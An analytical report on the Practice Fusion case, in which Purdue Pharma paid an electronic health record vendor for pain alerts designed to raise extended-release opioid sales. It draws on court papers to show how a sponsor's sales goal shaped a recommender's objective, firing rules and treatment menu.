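# Conflicts of interest in recommender objectives: lessons from paid prescribing alerts in electronic health records

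## Electronic health records, clinical alerts and the law on kickbacks

Practice Fusion was a San Francisco company that made record-keeping software for doctors' offices. From July 2016 until the spring of 2019, the software showed doctors a set of three alerts about their patients' pain. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, had paid for the alerts and helped design them. In January 2020, Practice Fusion admitted that the payment was a kickback. This was the first criminal case that US prosecutors had brought against a maker of health-record software.

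The Practice Fusion case is an example of a wider problem. People often choose from options selected by a system such as a search engine, shopping site or chatbot, and a company may have paid to influence the selection. Outsiders can rarely tell when this has happened, but they can in this case because the court papers quote emails in which staff discussed what the alerts were for.

### How an alert works

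An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a doctor reads and writes a patient's record and orders drugs and tests. It can also respond to what is in the record, for example by warning a doctor who orders a drug to which the patient is allergic. Such warnings are one form of clinical decision support (CDS), the part of the software that shows a doctor advice or reminders fitted to the patient.

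Pop-up alerts are the best-known kind of CDS. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that sets standards for such software, described other kinds in its tip sheet *Clinical Decision Support* (2014). They include ready-made sets of orders for a given disease, templates for writing up a visit, and a screen that turns abnormal blood pressure readings red. ONC also warned of "alert fatigue", in which doctors who see too many alerts begin to dismiss them without paying attention.

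ONC's *Test Procedure for §170.314(a)(8) Clinical Decision Support*, a draft procedure for testing EHR software, describes the parts of an alert. A rule checks patient data, such as diagnoses, medications, laboratory results or vital signs, for a condition ("if patient has problem Y"). If the data meet the condition, a message suggests an action ("order lab test X"), and a setting determines which staff see it. For example, a rule might check for patients with diabetes who have had no blood-sugar test for six months. When a doctor opens such a patient's chart, a message suggests ordering the test, and the doctor can agree or close the message. The alert works the same way regardless of who wrote the rule or why.

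### Why the software had alerts at all

Congress created incentive programmes through which Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance schemes for mainly older and poorer Americans, paid clinicians to use EHRs. It made decision support a central part of these programmes. Clinicians had to use certified software to receive the payments. Certification was voluntary for vendors, but customers of a vendor without it would have to forgo the payments.

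Certified software had to be able to run decision support, and clinicians had to use it. Under the stage of the programme that ONC described in 2014, each eligible clinician had to run five decision-support interventions for the whole reporting period. Where possible, these had to relate to at least four clinical quality measures, which are federal measures of particular aspects of care. One of these measures, which Practice Fusion and Purdue later attached to their contract, concerned assessing pain and recording a follow-up plan. Clinicians also had to run checks for drug interactions and allergies in addition to the five interventions. By December 2023, certified software supported the care given by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*.

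The rules put alert software into every certified product and gave doctors a financial reason to use it. They did not require anyone to run pop-ups, about pain or anything else, and ONC told its auditors to accept less intrusive forms of decision support.

The rule-writers evidently expected that outsiders might pay for some of the content. Certified software had to let users look up who had developed an intervention and who had funded its technical implementation. This requirement appeared in the 2014 test procedure and the 2015 rule from HHS, the federal health department, and ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) still listed it. ONC has since begun to cut back such disclosure requirements. Under HTI-5, which it finalised in October 2026, vendors will no longer have to tell users who paid for a predictive tool such as a sepsis alert, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed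 when the label comes off?* (2026).

### Free software, paid for by others

Practice Fusion provided its internet-based EHR for free. Tens of thousands of clinicians used it during millions of patient visits each month, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true. The company's income came from several sources, including drug companies that paid it to create alerts. A sponsored alert is a decision-support message that a company with something to sell has paid to have built or displayed.

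A vendor that charges doctors for software has to please doctors. Practice Fusion had to please them too, since sponsors were unlikely to pay for alerts that no doctor would see, but the money for the alerts came from the sponsors. A sponsored alert may still benefit patients, for example when a vaccine maker pays for a reminder that exactly follows the official vaccination schedule. Practice Fusion had run a programme funded by a vaccine maker, and it sent news stories about that programme to Purdue as part of its sales effort.

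The key issue is how much the sponsor gets to decide. In a January 2020 press release, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the Department of Justice alleged that Practice Fusion let drug companies select the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for when it would appear, and in some cases draft its wording. The allegation covered Purdue's alerts and thirteen other arrangements. The settlement exceeded the $100 million that Allscripts, another health-software company, had paid for Practice Fusion in 2018, a price reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Practice Fusion to pay $145M settlement, resolves kickback allegations*.

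### Long-acting and short-acting opioids

Opioids are painkillers in the same family as morphine, and they can cause addiction. An immediate-release opioid (IRO) takes effect quickly and wears off within hours. An extended-release opioid (ERO) releases the drug slowly, over half a day or more. Purdue sold three EROs under the names OxyContin, Butrans and Hysingla.

The Food and Drug Administration approves a label for each drug that sets out its proper use. As of 2015, the label for Purdue's leading extended-release opioid covered only pain severe enough to need daily, round-the-clock, long-term opioid treatment, and only when alternatives were inadequate. Doctors were to reserve the drug for patients for whom non-opioid drugs or immediate-release opioids had failed, were not tolerated, or would not relieve pain enough. The stated reason was the greater risk of overdose and death with extended-release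 forms. The label also restricted prescribing to clinicians who knew how to use potent opioids for chronic pain.

In March 2016, four months before the pain alerts went live, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline with similar advice. It recommended non-opioid treatment over opioids for chronic pain. It advised doctors who did start an opioid to prescribe an immediate-release one at the lowest effective dose, and to reserve extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain in patients who had already taken an immediate-release opioid daily for at least a week.

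The label and the guideline together put EROs near the end of a sequence of treatments, so a company selling EROs made no sale when a patient did well on an earlier step.

### The Anti-Kickback Statute

The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime knowingly and willfully to pay or take money for recommending goods that federal health programmes pay for. As prosecutors applied it to Practice Fusion, the offence has four elements:

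1. Somebody solicits or receives "remuneration", which means anything of value. Asking is enough. Practice Fusion did both, and its contract with Purdue came to $959,700.
2. The remuneration is in return for "arranging for or recommending" an order. The person who takes it need not be the one who signs the prescription. Purdue's money went to the company whose software advised the doctors.
3. A federal health programme may pay for the goods, in whole or in part. Medicare and Medicaid cover prescription opioids for many patients, and federal programmes did pay for a share of Purdue's ERO sales.
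4. The person acts knowingly and willfully. Practice Fusion admitted that it knew the law forbade selling alerts on the strength of the sponsor's expected return.

The list does not include harm to a patient or a wrong prescription. Prosecutors also did not insist that sales be the only aim. Practice Fusion admitted to designing the alerts with "a purpose" of increasing Purdue's ERO sales. When Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020, its chairman likewise admitted that higher sales were "one purpose" of the alerts, according to the Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*. An alert might therefore do some medical good and still involve a crime, though lawyers dispute how far the statute reaches.

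Purdue was guilty too because the statute covers the payer as well as the recipient. Prosecutors charged both companies with conspiracy, which requires an agreement to commit the offence and at least one act towards it. A federal court did not sentence Purdue until April 2026, for this and for much larger offences in marketing opioids.

### How a kickback makes a bill false

The False Claims Act is a civil law that lets the government, or a whistleblower on its behalf, recover money that somebody obtained by false claims. Suppose that a doctor sees a sponsored alert and prescribes the sponsor's drug to a Medicare patient. The pharmacy supplies the drug and bills Medicare. The patient, drug and price on the bill are all correct. But since 2010 the Anti-Kickback Statute has provided that a claim for goods "resulting from" a kickback counts as false, so Medicare did not owe the money. The government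 can sue the company that caused the claim, even if that company never billed Medicare and the doctor and pharmacist knew nothing of the arrangement. In the Department of Justice release, officials called such claims "tainted by the kickback arrangement".

Practice Fusion's civil settlement also covered false claims unrelated to drug companies. The government alleged that the company had obtained certification by hiding its software's inability to export standard summaries of all patients' records. Doctors who relied on the certificate then unknowingly made false statements when they applied for incentive payments. Cases against other software vendors are often about this kind of conduct, so those cases are poor evidence about paid alerts.

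### Charges, admissions and a deferred prosecution

Practice Fusion signed a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) instead of going to trial. In a DPA, prosecutors file charges but drop them later if the company admits the facts and keeps set terms. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) put the case on hold for three years, after which prosecutors would ask the court to dismiss the charges for good if Practice Fusion had complied. If it broke the terms, they could revive the case and use the company's admissions against it. The deal would lapse if the judge declined to defer the prosecution. A company that completes a DPA has admitted to a crime but has no conviction. The agreement did not protect individual employees.

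Two documents attached to the agreement give nearly the same account but do not carry equal weight. The statement of facts contains what Practice Fusion admitted, while the Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), the formal charging document, contains prosecutors' allegations, some of which go further. Prosecutors alleged that the pain alerts "caused" doctors to focus on pain, whereas Practice Fusion admitted only that the alerts "suggested" it. Prosecutors also alleged that Practice Fusion understood drug companies in general to be paying because alerts could boost their sales, but the company's matching admission covers only Purdue.

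### Why a fixed rule counts as a recommender

A recommender is any system that chooses which options a person sees and in what order or form. Its objective is the outcome people designed it to produce, tuned it toward or judged it by, whether or not anyone wrote that outcome into the code. A conflict of interest arises when someone others rely on for advice stands to gain from giving particular advice. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict of interest even when she prescribes well.

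Engineers tend to reserve the word "recommender" for systems that learn from data. They specify a quantity, such as clicks, and a training process adjusts the program to increase it. A fixed rule, such as "if the patient is over 65 and has had no flu vaccine, suggest one", contains no such quantity, but somebody still had to choose the age, the wording and the options on offer. Lowering the age to 50 would set off the alert for more patients and sell more vaccine. If the people in charge watch sales and revise the rule to raise them, sales have become the objective, and they are doing by hand roughly what training does by machine. An objective is a paid objective if it gives weight to a third party's payment or sales and nobody has told the user.

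Federal rules also treat the two sorts of system as related. A 2023 rule placed both under the heading of decision support, in separate categories. It defined predictive tools as those that "derive relationships from training data" and produce an output such as a prediction or a recommendation (DLA Piper, *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program*, 2023). The other category covered tools that follow rules written in advance from expert consensus.

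Arguably, only the designers of a rule have aims, not the rule itself. This makes no difference to the doctor, who sees the same message either way, but it matters a lot to an investigator. An investigator who read only the code of a sponsored alert would find thresholds, messages and a menu, but probably no mention of sales. The objective would be in the contracts, emails and reports to the sponsor.

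Purdue paid Practice Fusion nearly $1 million between April and December 2016 to put the pain alerts into Practice Fusion's software. Practice Fusion admitted that it had solicited and taken this money as a kickback in return for alerts meant to increase Purdue's sales of extended-release opioids. It did not admit the civil allegations about its thirteen other sponsored arrangements or its software's certification. It agreed to pay $145 million, including about $26.4 million in a criminal fine and forfeiture and $118.6 million to settle the civil claims.

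## How the drug maker's sales goal became the purpose of the alert

When Practice Fusion and Purdue began talking in the autumn of 2013, they discussed an alert that would have helped doctors judge whether long-term opioid treatment suited a patient, partly by checking for a history of substance abuse. They never pursued it. Practice Fusion admitted in the Department of Justice's statement of facts that the two companies instead developed an alert to increase sales of Purdue's extended-release opioids (EROs).

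The statement gives no reason for the change. One possible reason is that a working screening alert would have stopped some prescriptions for drugs the likely sponsor sold. But screening could also have increased sales, since a doctor with a screening tool may feel safer about starting a patient on an opioid. Whatever the companies wanted from screening in 2013, by March 2015 Practice Fusion was valuing it by its effect on Purdue's revenue. That month, a Practice Fusion executive was still proposing to work out the "commercial impact" of screening more patients "for pain and risk of opioid abuse".

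### From falling doses to a sales pitch

In May 2014 a Purdue employee forwarded a news story about Practice Fusion's vaccine programme to Purdue's chief executive, adding that Purdue was trying to get its own pain tools into the same software. The chief executive replied, "The key is understanding how it grows or protects scripts [prescriptions]," according to the Department of Justice's charges against Practice Fusion.

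By the following spring, Purdue was worried about OxyContin doses in particular. A Practice Fusion sales representative told colleagues that the average dose was declining and that doctors had become hesitant about high doses, mostly because of "political pressure". As a result, the representative wrote, Purdue was "toying with the idea" of having doctors assess pain at every visit and before every prescription. Assessing pain is good medical practice, but Purdue was considering it as a way to reverse the decline in doses.

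On March 31, 2015, Practice Fusion staff visited Purdue's headquarters and proposed an alert based on the "brand objectives" of Purdue's three extended-release opioids. One of their slides set out a target group for each drug. The first group was patients who had never taken opioids. A year later, the CDC advised that if such patients needed an opioid, doctors should start with an immediate-release one. The other two groups were patients already taking immediate-release oxycodone or hydrocodone, the active ingredients of OxyContin and Hysingla. The slide also listed savings cards for patients and a pain assessment at every visit.

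Purdue confirmed that it wanted to "target" both patients new to opioids and patients using immediate-release opioids. It would also earn more if the alert helped to keep "an appropriate patient on a consistent dose". The project therefore had three commercial aims: to bring in new patients, to convert patients from immediate-release opioids, and to keep existing patients from moving to lower doses or stopping the drug.

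Purdue had the sales goal, but Practice Fusion did much of the pushing for an alert that would serve it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement with Purdue Pharma L.P.* (2020) lists facts that Purdue accepted, including that Practice Fusion had presented the programme as a possible way to increase prescriptions for Purdue's EROs. A Practice Fusion executive also wrote in April 2015 of the "urgency" of bringing in revenue.

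### The return-on-investment model

The day after the pitch, Practice Fusion staff were already discussing how to put a dollar value on the alert. An email of April 1 suggested three sources of value for Purdue:

1. keeping a patient on a consistent dose of one of its drugs for the two-year term of the programme;
2. converting a patient from an IRO to an ERO, and then keeping the dose consistent;
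3. gaining a percentage of the market for branded EROs.

The director of national accounts built the model and later became the only employee to earn a commission on the deal. The executive who planned the work had also assigned the company's chief medical officer to it.

In the April 24 version of the model, Purdue gained 2,777 patients and between $8,458,232 and $11,277,643 in additional opioid revenue, or about $3,046 to $4,061 per patient. The number of patients is the same at both ends of the range, so only the revenue per patient differs. The higher figure is exactly four-thirds of the lower one, which suggests that somebody varied a single assumption, such as how long a patient would stay on the drug.

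Practice Fusion calculated that Purdue's revenue from the alerts would be 5.8 to 7.8 times their cost. These multiples do not measure profit, and they do not apply to the $959,700 that Purdue eventually paid. Dividing the projected revenue by the multiple gives a cost of about $1.45 million at either end of the range, so Practice Fusion was apparently working with a larger budget in April 2015 than the one in the final contract. Against the final price, the same revenue would be 8.8 to 11.8 times the cost, but this comparison is unreliable because the early version of the model assumed a two-year programme and Purdue contracted for only one year of alerts.

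Even a small change in prescribing would have made the alert worth buying. At the model's value per patient, 236 to 315 extra patients would have brought in revenue equal to the final price. Roughly 30,000 practices used the software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020), so about one extra patient for every hundred practices would have been enough. Even the full forecast of 2,777 patients amounts to one for every eleven practices, which is too small a change for any individual doctor to notice in their own prescribing.

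Purdue made its own estimate in September 2015. A marketing employee wrote to colleagues that Practice Fusion's figure was high and that they should be more conservative, to "under promise and over deliver". The resulting numbers, which appear in the Department of Justice's charges against Purdue, look very different from Practice Fusion's.

| | Practice Fusion, April 2015 | Purdue, September 2015 |
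|---|---|---|
| Patients gained | 2,777 users of Purdue's EROs | 22,500 patients switching to EROs |
| Cost | about $1.45 million (implied) | about $1 million |
| Return | 5.8 to 7.8 times cost | 2 times cost, later cut to 1.31 |
| Value per patient | $3,046 to $4,061 | roughly $90 (implied) |

Purdue expected eight times as many patients and a small fraction of the money from each. Some of the gap may come from definitions. For instance, Purdue counted patients switching to any company's ERO, and may have assumed that most would fill only one or two prescriptions. Even so, estimates this far apart are poor evidence of what the alert would do. But both models counted patients moved onto EROs and the money that would follow, which is much better evidence of what the two companies wanted from the alert. The court papers describe no entry in either model for patients whose pain improved or who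 became addicted.

The model also shaped what the companies planned to measure. The April 1 email proposed tracking Purdue's share of branded EROs on the platform and "potential new market entrants to ERO therapy", meaning patients. Staff would then develop "outcomes measures that can map back to these metrics". In medicine an outcome is usually what happens to the patient, such as less pain or better sleep, but staff planned to choose outcomes that matched the sponsor's revenue.

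### Keeping the purpose off paper

Practice Fusion's best argument for an alert was the expected return on investment (ROI), but the company knew that it could not lawfully sell one on that basis. On April 22, the director of national accounts wrote that the proposal was going to marketers, so "the idea of ROI has to be part of the plan".

Staff decided to present the return on investment (ROI) aloud. "Don't include the ROI in the proposal," the same director told colleagues the next day. "We'll walk the client through the ROI." A draft presentation that staff circulated on April 24 still had a slide with an expected return of 5.8 to 1, but they removed every reference to ROI before the April 30 meeting with Purdue. An executive described the final version as concise enough to let them "voice over" the programme's commercial impact. In May, one employee asked another for the "final pricing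 model", then clarified with a winking face that, "without saying ROI", he meant "the ROI spreadsheet".

Prosecutors pointed out that health care companies commonly check such presentations for legal compliance. If Purdue's lawyers had reviewed the final slides, they would have seen a proposal about managing pain, with no forecast of extra opioid sales.

Practice Fusion also offered Purdue a study. An executive wrote on April 29 that the goal was "to sell it as a study" while getting commercial money "moved over or added to the funding". A drug company's medical or research staff would normally handle a study of how doctors treat pain. But when Practice Fusion returned to Purdue's headquarters on September 1 to ask for about $1 million, its audience was marketing staff for all three ERO brands. According to an internal email the next day, the product managers had no interest in research: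 "For them, this was all about marketing." The sender had assured them that Practice Fusion would measure success by measures such as switches from IROs to EROs.

Practice Fusion admitted that it included the study partly to make the deal look like a legitimate medical project. The project did involve research. The contract set aside money for it, and the companies later presented a poster at a symposium. A real study used as cover is harder to spot than an invented one.

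A careful reader could also have worked out the project's purpose from one line in the written materials. Three days after the September meeting, Practice Fusion sent Purdue a revised presentation with a new slide of "Project Goals". Most of the slide used the language of medical education. Doctors would learn about "appropriate patients" for EROs, and the alerts would identify "care gaps". Further down, Practice Fusion promised Purdue an analysis of how well the alerts worked, with a "focus on IR/non opioid to ERO conversion".

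Prosecutors called phrases such as "appropriate patients" euphemisms. The companies intended to count conversions to extended-release opioids (EROs), but the court papers describe no plan to count how many of the converted patients met the conditions on the label. Without that count, an unsuitable conversion would have added as much to the project's success as a suitable one. This weakens the possible defense that some patients need an ERO but do not get one, and that a company may honestly want doctors to find them.

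### The contract and the kickoff call

In autumn 2015, Purdue's marketing staff added the alert to their list of tactics for 2016. Purdue has admitted that an employee wrote on internal forms that the programme's objective was to grow "ERO prescriptions within the Practice Fusion eHR". Purdue split the cost equally among the three brands' marketing budgets.

The contract took effect on March 1, 2016. Purdue agreed to pay $959,700, of which $144,600 (about 15 percent) was for a "Retrospective Analysis", a study of existing records, and $815,100 was for work on the alert. Practice Fusion later forfeited the same amount under its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. It also admitted that the companies used the value of the extra prescriptions to justify the payment.

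None of this was in the contract, where the companies promised to follow national guidelines and not to encourage doctors to prescribe Purdue's own products. The contract directed the programme at treatment with IROs and with long-term NSAIDs (anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen), and it called for "awareness messages" to doctors who prescribed those drugs. Those were the doctors whose patients Purdue hoped to convert, but only someone who knew its sales targets would see anything odd in these terms.

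Within weeks the two companies held a call to start designing the alert. In an internal summary of the call, Practice Fusion defined the programme's "success" as "increased prescriptions for Purdue meds APPROPRIATELY (EROs in general and specifically Purdue's)". "APPROPRIATELY" may have been a sincere reminder or a nervous one, but the writer was still measuring success by prescriptions, and by Purdue's in particular, which the contract had ruled out. Prosecutors cited another summary, circulated in both companies, that gave the "primary goal" as increasing prescriptions for Purdue's medications.

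In May 2016, two months before the launch, a Practice Fusion employee working on the data analysis complained to colleagues that he kept "hearing the client revert back to 'Rx lift' as the primary objective". Rx lift, an increase in prescriptions, had come up at the kickoff meeting and again the week before he wrote. Somebody had since said the aim of the analysis was to "meet all marketing science objectives" and then whatever research objectives they could get to. This did not match the analysis plan that Purdue had "approved" (the quotation marks are the employee's).

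The complaint is valuable evidence because the man who wrote it wanted to know which goals to work toward and was not trying to sell anything. His plan had one set of goals, but his client kept talking about another.

### Why the alert did not need to name a drug

The finished alerts mentioned extended-release opioids only as a class, in a menu of possible treatments, and never named OxyContin or any other brand. At first this seems to count in Purdue's favour, because a company that wanted to buy sales would presumably want its own product named.

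Purdue had less need than most companies for the alert to name its drugs. It had told Practice Fusion that it held 83 percent of the market for branded EROs. If an alert led doctors to write 100 more prescriptions for branded EROs, and they chose among the brands in the usual proportions, Purdue would make 83 of the sales without being named. Naming its drugs could have gained it at most another 17, and would have made the alert look like an advertisement. For a company with a tenth of the market, 90 of the 100 prescriptions would go to rivals. An unbranded alert is therefore a good purchase mainly for a company that dominates its class of drugs.

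This argument has weak points. The 83 percent was Purdue's own figure, as a Practice Fusion employee recorded it, and it left out generic drugs. If many of the extra prescriptions were for generic EROs, Purdue's share of the benefit would have been smaller. Doctors responding to an alert might also choose differently from doctors in general. But Purdue's marketers evidently found the reasoning good enough. They described the alert internally as a way to "Grow the ERO market" and used the company's share of the branded market to calculate their return of 2 to 1. *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025) found that spending on Purdue's products was higher where more doctors had adopted Practice Fusion, so Purdue's sales may have grown as the marketers expected.

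The argument also explains how the companies could sign the contract so easily. They had promised not to encourage the use of a Purdue-specific product. An alert that promoted the whole class arguably complied with the wording of that promise while giving Purdue most of what it wanted. A reviewer who searched the software for Purdue's brand names would not have found any.

### Stated objective, working objective and success measure

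By the spring of 2016 the project had two objectives. The objective stated in the contract was to help doctors assess and treat pain according to national guidelines, but the working objective in the emails and call notes was to increase ERO prescriptions. The two could have coexisted if every additional ERO prescription had been medically appropriate. One way to find out which objective governed the project is to ask what result each company would have considered a failure.

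If the alert had worked as the contract described, doctors would have assessed pain more often, followed the guidelines and sent more patients to physical therapy, and prescriptions for extended-release opioids (EROs) would have fallen. That would have met the contract's aims, but the programme would have failed by the definition in the kickoff notes. By the same definition, it would have succeeded if doctors had ignored the guidelines and switched thousands of patients from immediate-release opioids (IROs) to EROs. The success measure separates the two objectives in a way that a mission statement cannot, because it commits people in advance to being pleased by one result and disappointed by the other. It also affects the design, since staff who know what the client will count have a reason to prefer whichever draft should raise the count.

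However, companies can change a measure for the sake of appearances, as Purdue did. In June 2016, after its in-house physician raised concerns about the commercial focus, Purdue revised the plan for analysing the results. A Purdue analyst told a colleague that the biggest difference was "measuring by compounds" (drug ingredients) instead of focusing on EROs, switches from IROs, and the lift to Purdue's products. The alerts went live unchanged the next month. An outsider who saw only the new plan would have seen a fairly neutral measure, but the companies had built the alerts to satisfy the old one.

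Purdue was still interested in the old measure. When the two companies prepared to review the results that December, Practice Fusion had instructions to "show ERO prescribing as it tracks with CDS".

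## How the alert steered doctors

A sponsor's sales goal can affect prescriptions only through what doctors see on the screen. The three pain alerts, together called the Pain CDS, went live on July 6, 2016. The first asked doctors to record a pain score from zero to ten. The second suggested a Brief Pain Inventory (BPI), a questionnaire about how bad the pain has been over the past 24 hours and how it affects the patient's life. The third suggested a follow-up plan and offered a drop-down menu of treatments for it.

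### The rules and the menu

The Department of Justice's statement of facts describes when each alert appeared. As pseudocode, a plain-language sketch of a program, the rules look like this:

```
ALERT 1: pain score
  IF the patient has a visit
  THEN suggest recording a pain score (0 to 10)

ALERT 2: Brief Pain Inventory
  IF the patient has 2 or more scores of at least 4 in the past 3 months
     OR a diagnosis of chronic pain
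  THEN suggest a Brief Pain Inventory

ALERT 3: follow-up plan
  IF the patient has 2 or more scores of at least 4 within 4 months
     OR (chronic pain AND a completed Brief Pain Inventory)
  THEN suggest a follow-up plan and offer the menu
```

The condition for the first alert is an assumption, because the statement gives none.

The menu had ten lines in alphabetical order. They covered add-on drugs (such as skin creams), biofeedback, patient education, procedures (such as nerve stimulation), non-opioid painkillers, non-drug treatment (such as physical therapy), opioids, a note that the pain had resolved, referral to a pain specialist, and surgery. The seventh line read "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)".

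Consider an invented patient, a 40-year-old warehouse worker who has never taken an opioid and has no diagnosis of chronic pain.

1. On September 5 he sprains an ankle and rates the pain 5. His doctor records the score. He has only one score of at least 4, so no other alert appears. The ankle heals.
2. On November 14 he strains a shoulder and rates the pain 4. He now has two scores of at least 4 in three months, so the second alert suggests a BPI.
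3. The same two scores set off the third alert, whether or not the doctor completes the BPI. The doctor sees the menu, which includes long-acting opioids.

The patient has had two minor injuries, but the rules treat them as one continuing problem. Practice Fusion admitted that the alert suggested extended-release opioids (EROs) for patients like him, who had separate complaints of short-lived pain.

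If he had strained the shoulder on December 20 instead, the first score would have been too old for the second alert but not for the third, so his doctor would have seen the menu with no suggestion of a fuller assessment. The court papers do not explain why the limit was three months for the second alert and four for the third, and the difference may have been an oversight.

The doctor could still ignore all this. Choosing a line from the menu filled in the treatment plan, but the court papers do not describe this as ordering a drug or mention a preselected line. The menu therefore influenced doctors less than a ready-made opioid order would have.

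### The sponsor's edits

On January 29, 2016, a month before the contract took effect, Purdue's director of eMarketing proposed that the draft include a box doctors could check to record "Extended Release Opioid initiated". He thought it would "trigger the prescriber to assess again if a change in therapy is needed".

Purdue's head of marketing also wanted to see a mock-up before he approved the project, according to the Department of Justice's charges. The eMarketing director suggested showing him the workflow "with ERO message added", which "should do it for him". On February 3, Practice Fusion's director of national accounts sent back a draft that listed EROs as a treatment option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved the change.

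The eMarketing director and the director of national accounts were not physicians and knew little about treating pain or prescribing opioids. The chief medical officer was a physician but, as Practice Fusion admitted, also lacked experience with treating pain and prescribing extended-release opioids. By the label's standard for prescribers, the chief medical officer was arguably not qualified to prescribe the drugs whose inclusion in the alert needed approval.

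The menu that reached doctors mentioned long-acting opioids in parentheses on its opioid line. The court papers do not show that the proposed checkbox ever reached them.

Purdue's marketers then influenced the rest of the design. On April 5, a Purdue physician listed concerns about the project, including "BPI can increase ERO use". By April 8, the eMarketing director had "decided with the marketing team to use the BPI". The physician may have meant the remark as a warning, but a marketer could easily have read it as a recommendation. Later that month, the director helped define chronic pain for the alert, and according to a Purdue email, he "needs to sign off" on the alert's clinical logic.

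In April, Purdue asked Practice Fusion to list in the menu the treatments named in "Opioid Abuse in Chronic Pain", a 2016 *New England Journal of Medicine* article by Nora Volkow and Thomas McLellan, and to add opioids. In an email of April 14, Purdue staff discussed using the options that the article supported, "plus opioids?" The article was an odd source for a treatment menu, since it stated that it was not meant as clinical instruction in treating chronic pain. It also described the benefits of opioids for chronic pain as "much more questionable" than for acute pain. Boston University's *Policymakers Call for Guidelines, Training, and Research to Mitigate Unhealthy Opioid Use* summarised the article as urging prescribers to follow current guidelines on dosage and duration.

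EROs were in the draft by February 3, and Purdue did not ask for the article's list until April, so the article cannot have been the reason for offering EROs. Adding the list put respectable options next to one that the marketers had already requested.

Prosecutors alleged that the chief medical officer and a Purdue physician had both read the article and the CDC guideline and still approved the alert.

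### The alert compared with its sources

The companies attached Clinical Quality Measure 131 to their contract. Staff at both companies also circulated the *CDC Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Chronic Pain* (Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, 2016) soon after it came out. The guideline set dose limits in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), a unit that makes doses of different opioids comparable.

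The table compares the alert with the guideline, the label, the measure and the journal article.

| Point | Pain CDS | What the sources advised |
|---|---|---|
| When to make a plan | After two scores of at least 4 within four months, or for chronic pain once a BPI is complete | Measure: whenever an assessment finds pain |
| Severity of pain for an ERO | The menu could appear at 4 out of 10 | Guideline and label: severe pain that is continuous or needs round-the-clock treatment |
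| What to try first | Ten lines in alphabetical order | Guideline: non-drug and non-opioid treatment preferred. Label: EROs only if alternatives are inadequate |
| Which opioid to start with | Short-acting and long-acting on the same line | Guideline: short-acting first, for at least a week of daily use. Article: long-acting forms carry a higher risk of overdose or addiction |
| Acute pain | Two separate injuries could bring up the menu | Guideline: no EROs |
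| Dose | No limit or warning | Guideline: lowest effective dose, reassess at 50 MME a day, avoid or carefully justify 90. Article: more than 100 is a risk factor |
| Risk factors | None checked | Guideline and article: past overdose, substance-use disorder, use with benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) |
| Screening and monitoring | None | Article: risk questionnaires, prescription databases, urine tests, agreements with patients |
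| Who should prescribe | No restriction | Label: clinicians who know how to use potent opioids for chronic pain |

Listing opioids at all was the less serious departure. It was defensible because Dowell and colleagues did not require patients to "fail" every other treatment before trying an opioid, and they accepted that opioids might suit some patients regardless of previous treatment. Offering a long-acting opioid to someone who has never taken a short-acting one is much harder to defend. Dowell and colleagues put the evidence for starting with short-acting opioids in their weakest category, citing one fair-quality study in which patients who started on long-acting opioids had a higher risk of overdose. But they found no evidence that continuous use of long-acting opioids was safer or more effective, and the drug's label also supported starting with a short-acting opioid.

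The companies also had a possible excuse for leaving out risk questionnaires such as the Opioid Risk Tool. The journal article recommended them, but the CDC's review found them too inaccurate to sort patients into low and high risk. That would not explain the missing dose limits, since the same review found that patients on 50 to 99 MME a day had 1.9 to 4.6 times the overdose risk of patients on less than 20.

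Under Measure 131, a patient with no chronic pain who reported a single score of 5 needed a follow-up plan, but the third alert did not appear for such a patient. A doctor who relied on the alert would have failed the measure for that visit. This departure is the most puzzling, because Purdue had no obvious commercial reason to want it. Following the measure would have displayed the menu for more patients. Perhaps the companies wanted to concentrate on patients with more persistent pain or to avoid annoying doctors. The departure is better evidence that the companies did not take the measure seriously than that they used it to sell opioids.

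### Four ways of steering

The design could influence doctors through which alert existed, which patients triggered it, which options its menu listed, and which warnings it left out.

Because of alert fatigue, which alert a company builds matters even before anyone writes its rules. The companies dropped their early idea of a screening alert and instead built one that drew attention to pain. In August 2015, Practice Fusion's director of national accounts had described pain assessment tools as helping doctors "in the decision to initiate ERO products".

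Measure 131 gave the companies a respectable reason to ask about pain, but it did not require everything they built. Quality Insights's *Pain Assessment and Follow-Up* (2018), a later edition of the measure, accepted a simple rating such as 5 out of 10 as an assessment. If the 2016 edition did too, the first alert was enough to meet that part of the measure, and the BPI was not needed for it. The BPI is a legitimate questionnaire and one of the measure's accepted tools, but Purdue's marketers chose it after their own company's physician had linked it to more ERO use.

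The measure itself may have been a poor choice. The American College of Physicians (ACP), a professional body for specialists in internal medicine, declined to support it. In *Pain Assessment and Follow-up* (2017), ACP objected that clinicians' scores were already close to 100 percent and that the measure distracted from measuring how well patients could function. ACP also warned that using it could unintentionally promote opioid overuse. So a company that wanted to sell opioids could have benefited even from an alert that followed the measure exactly.

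The firing rules selected patients who needed a new plan based on pain scores, a chronic pain diagnosis and whether the doctor had completed a BPI. As the court papers describe them, the rules did not use the patient's medications, so they could not distinguish the warehouse worker, who had never taken an opioid, from a patient who had taken short-acting opioids for a year. The CDC guideline defined chronic pain as typically lasting more than three months and gave separate advice on acute pain. Three weeks after it was published, a Purdue email of April 8 claimed that no guidelines supported "teasing out chronic vs acute pain". Dowell and colleagues acknowledged that the boundary is not always clear, but that is a reason to ask the doctor which kind of pain the patient has.

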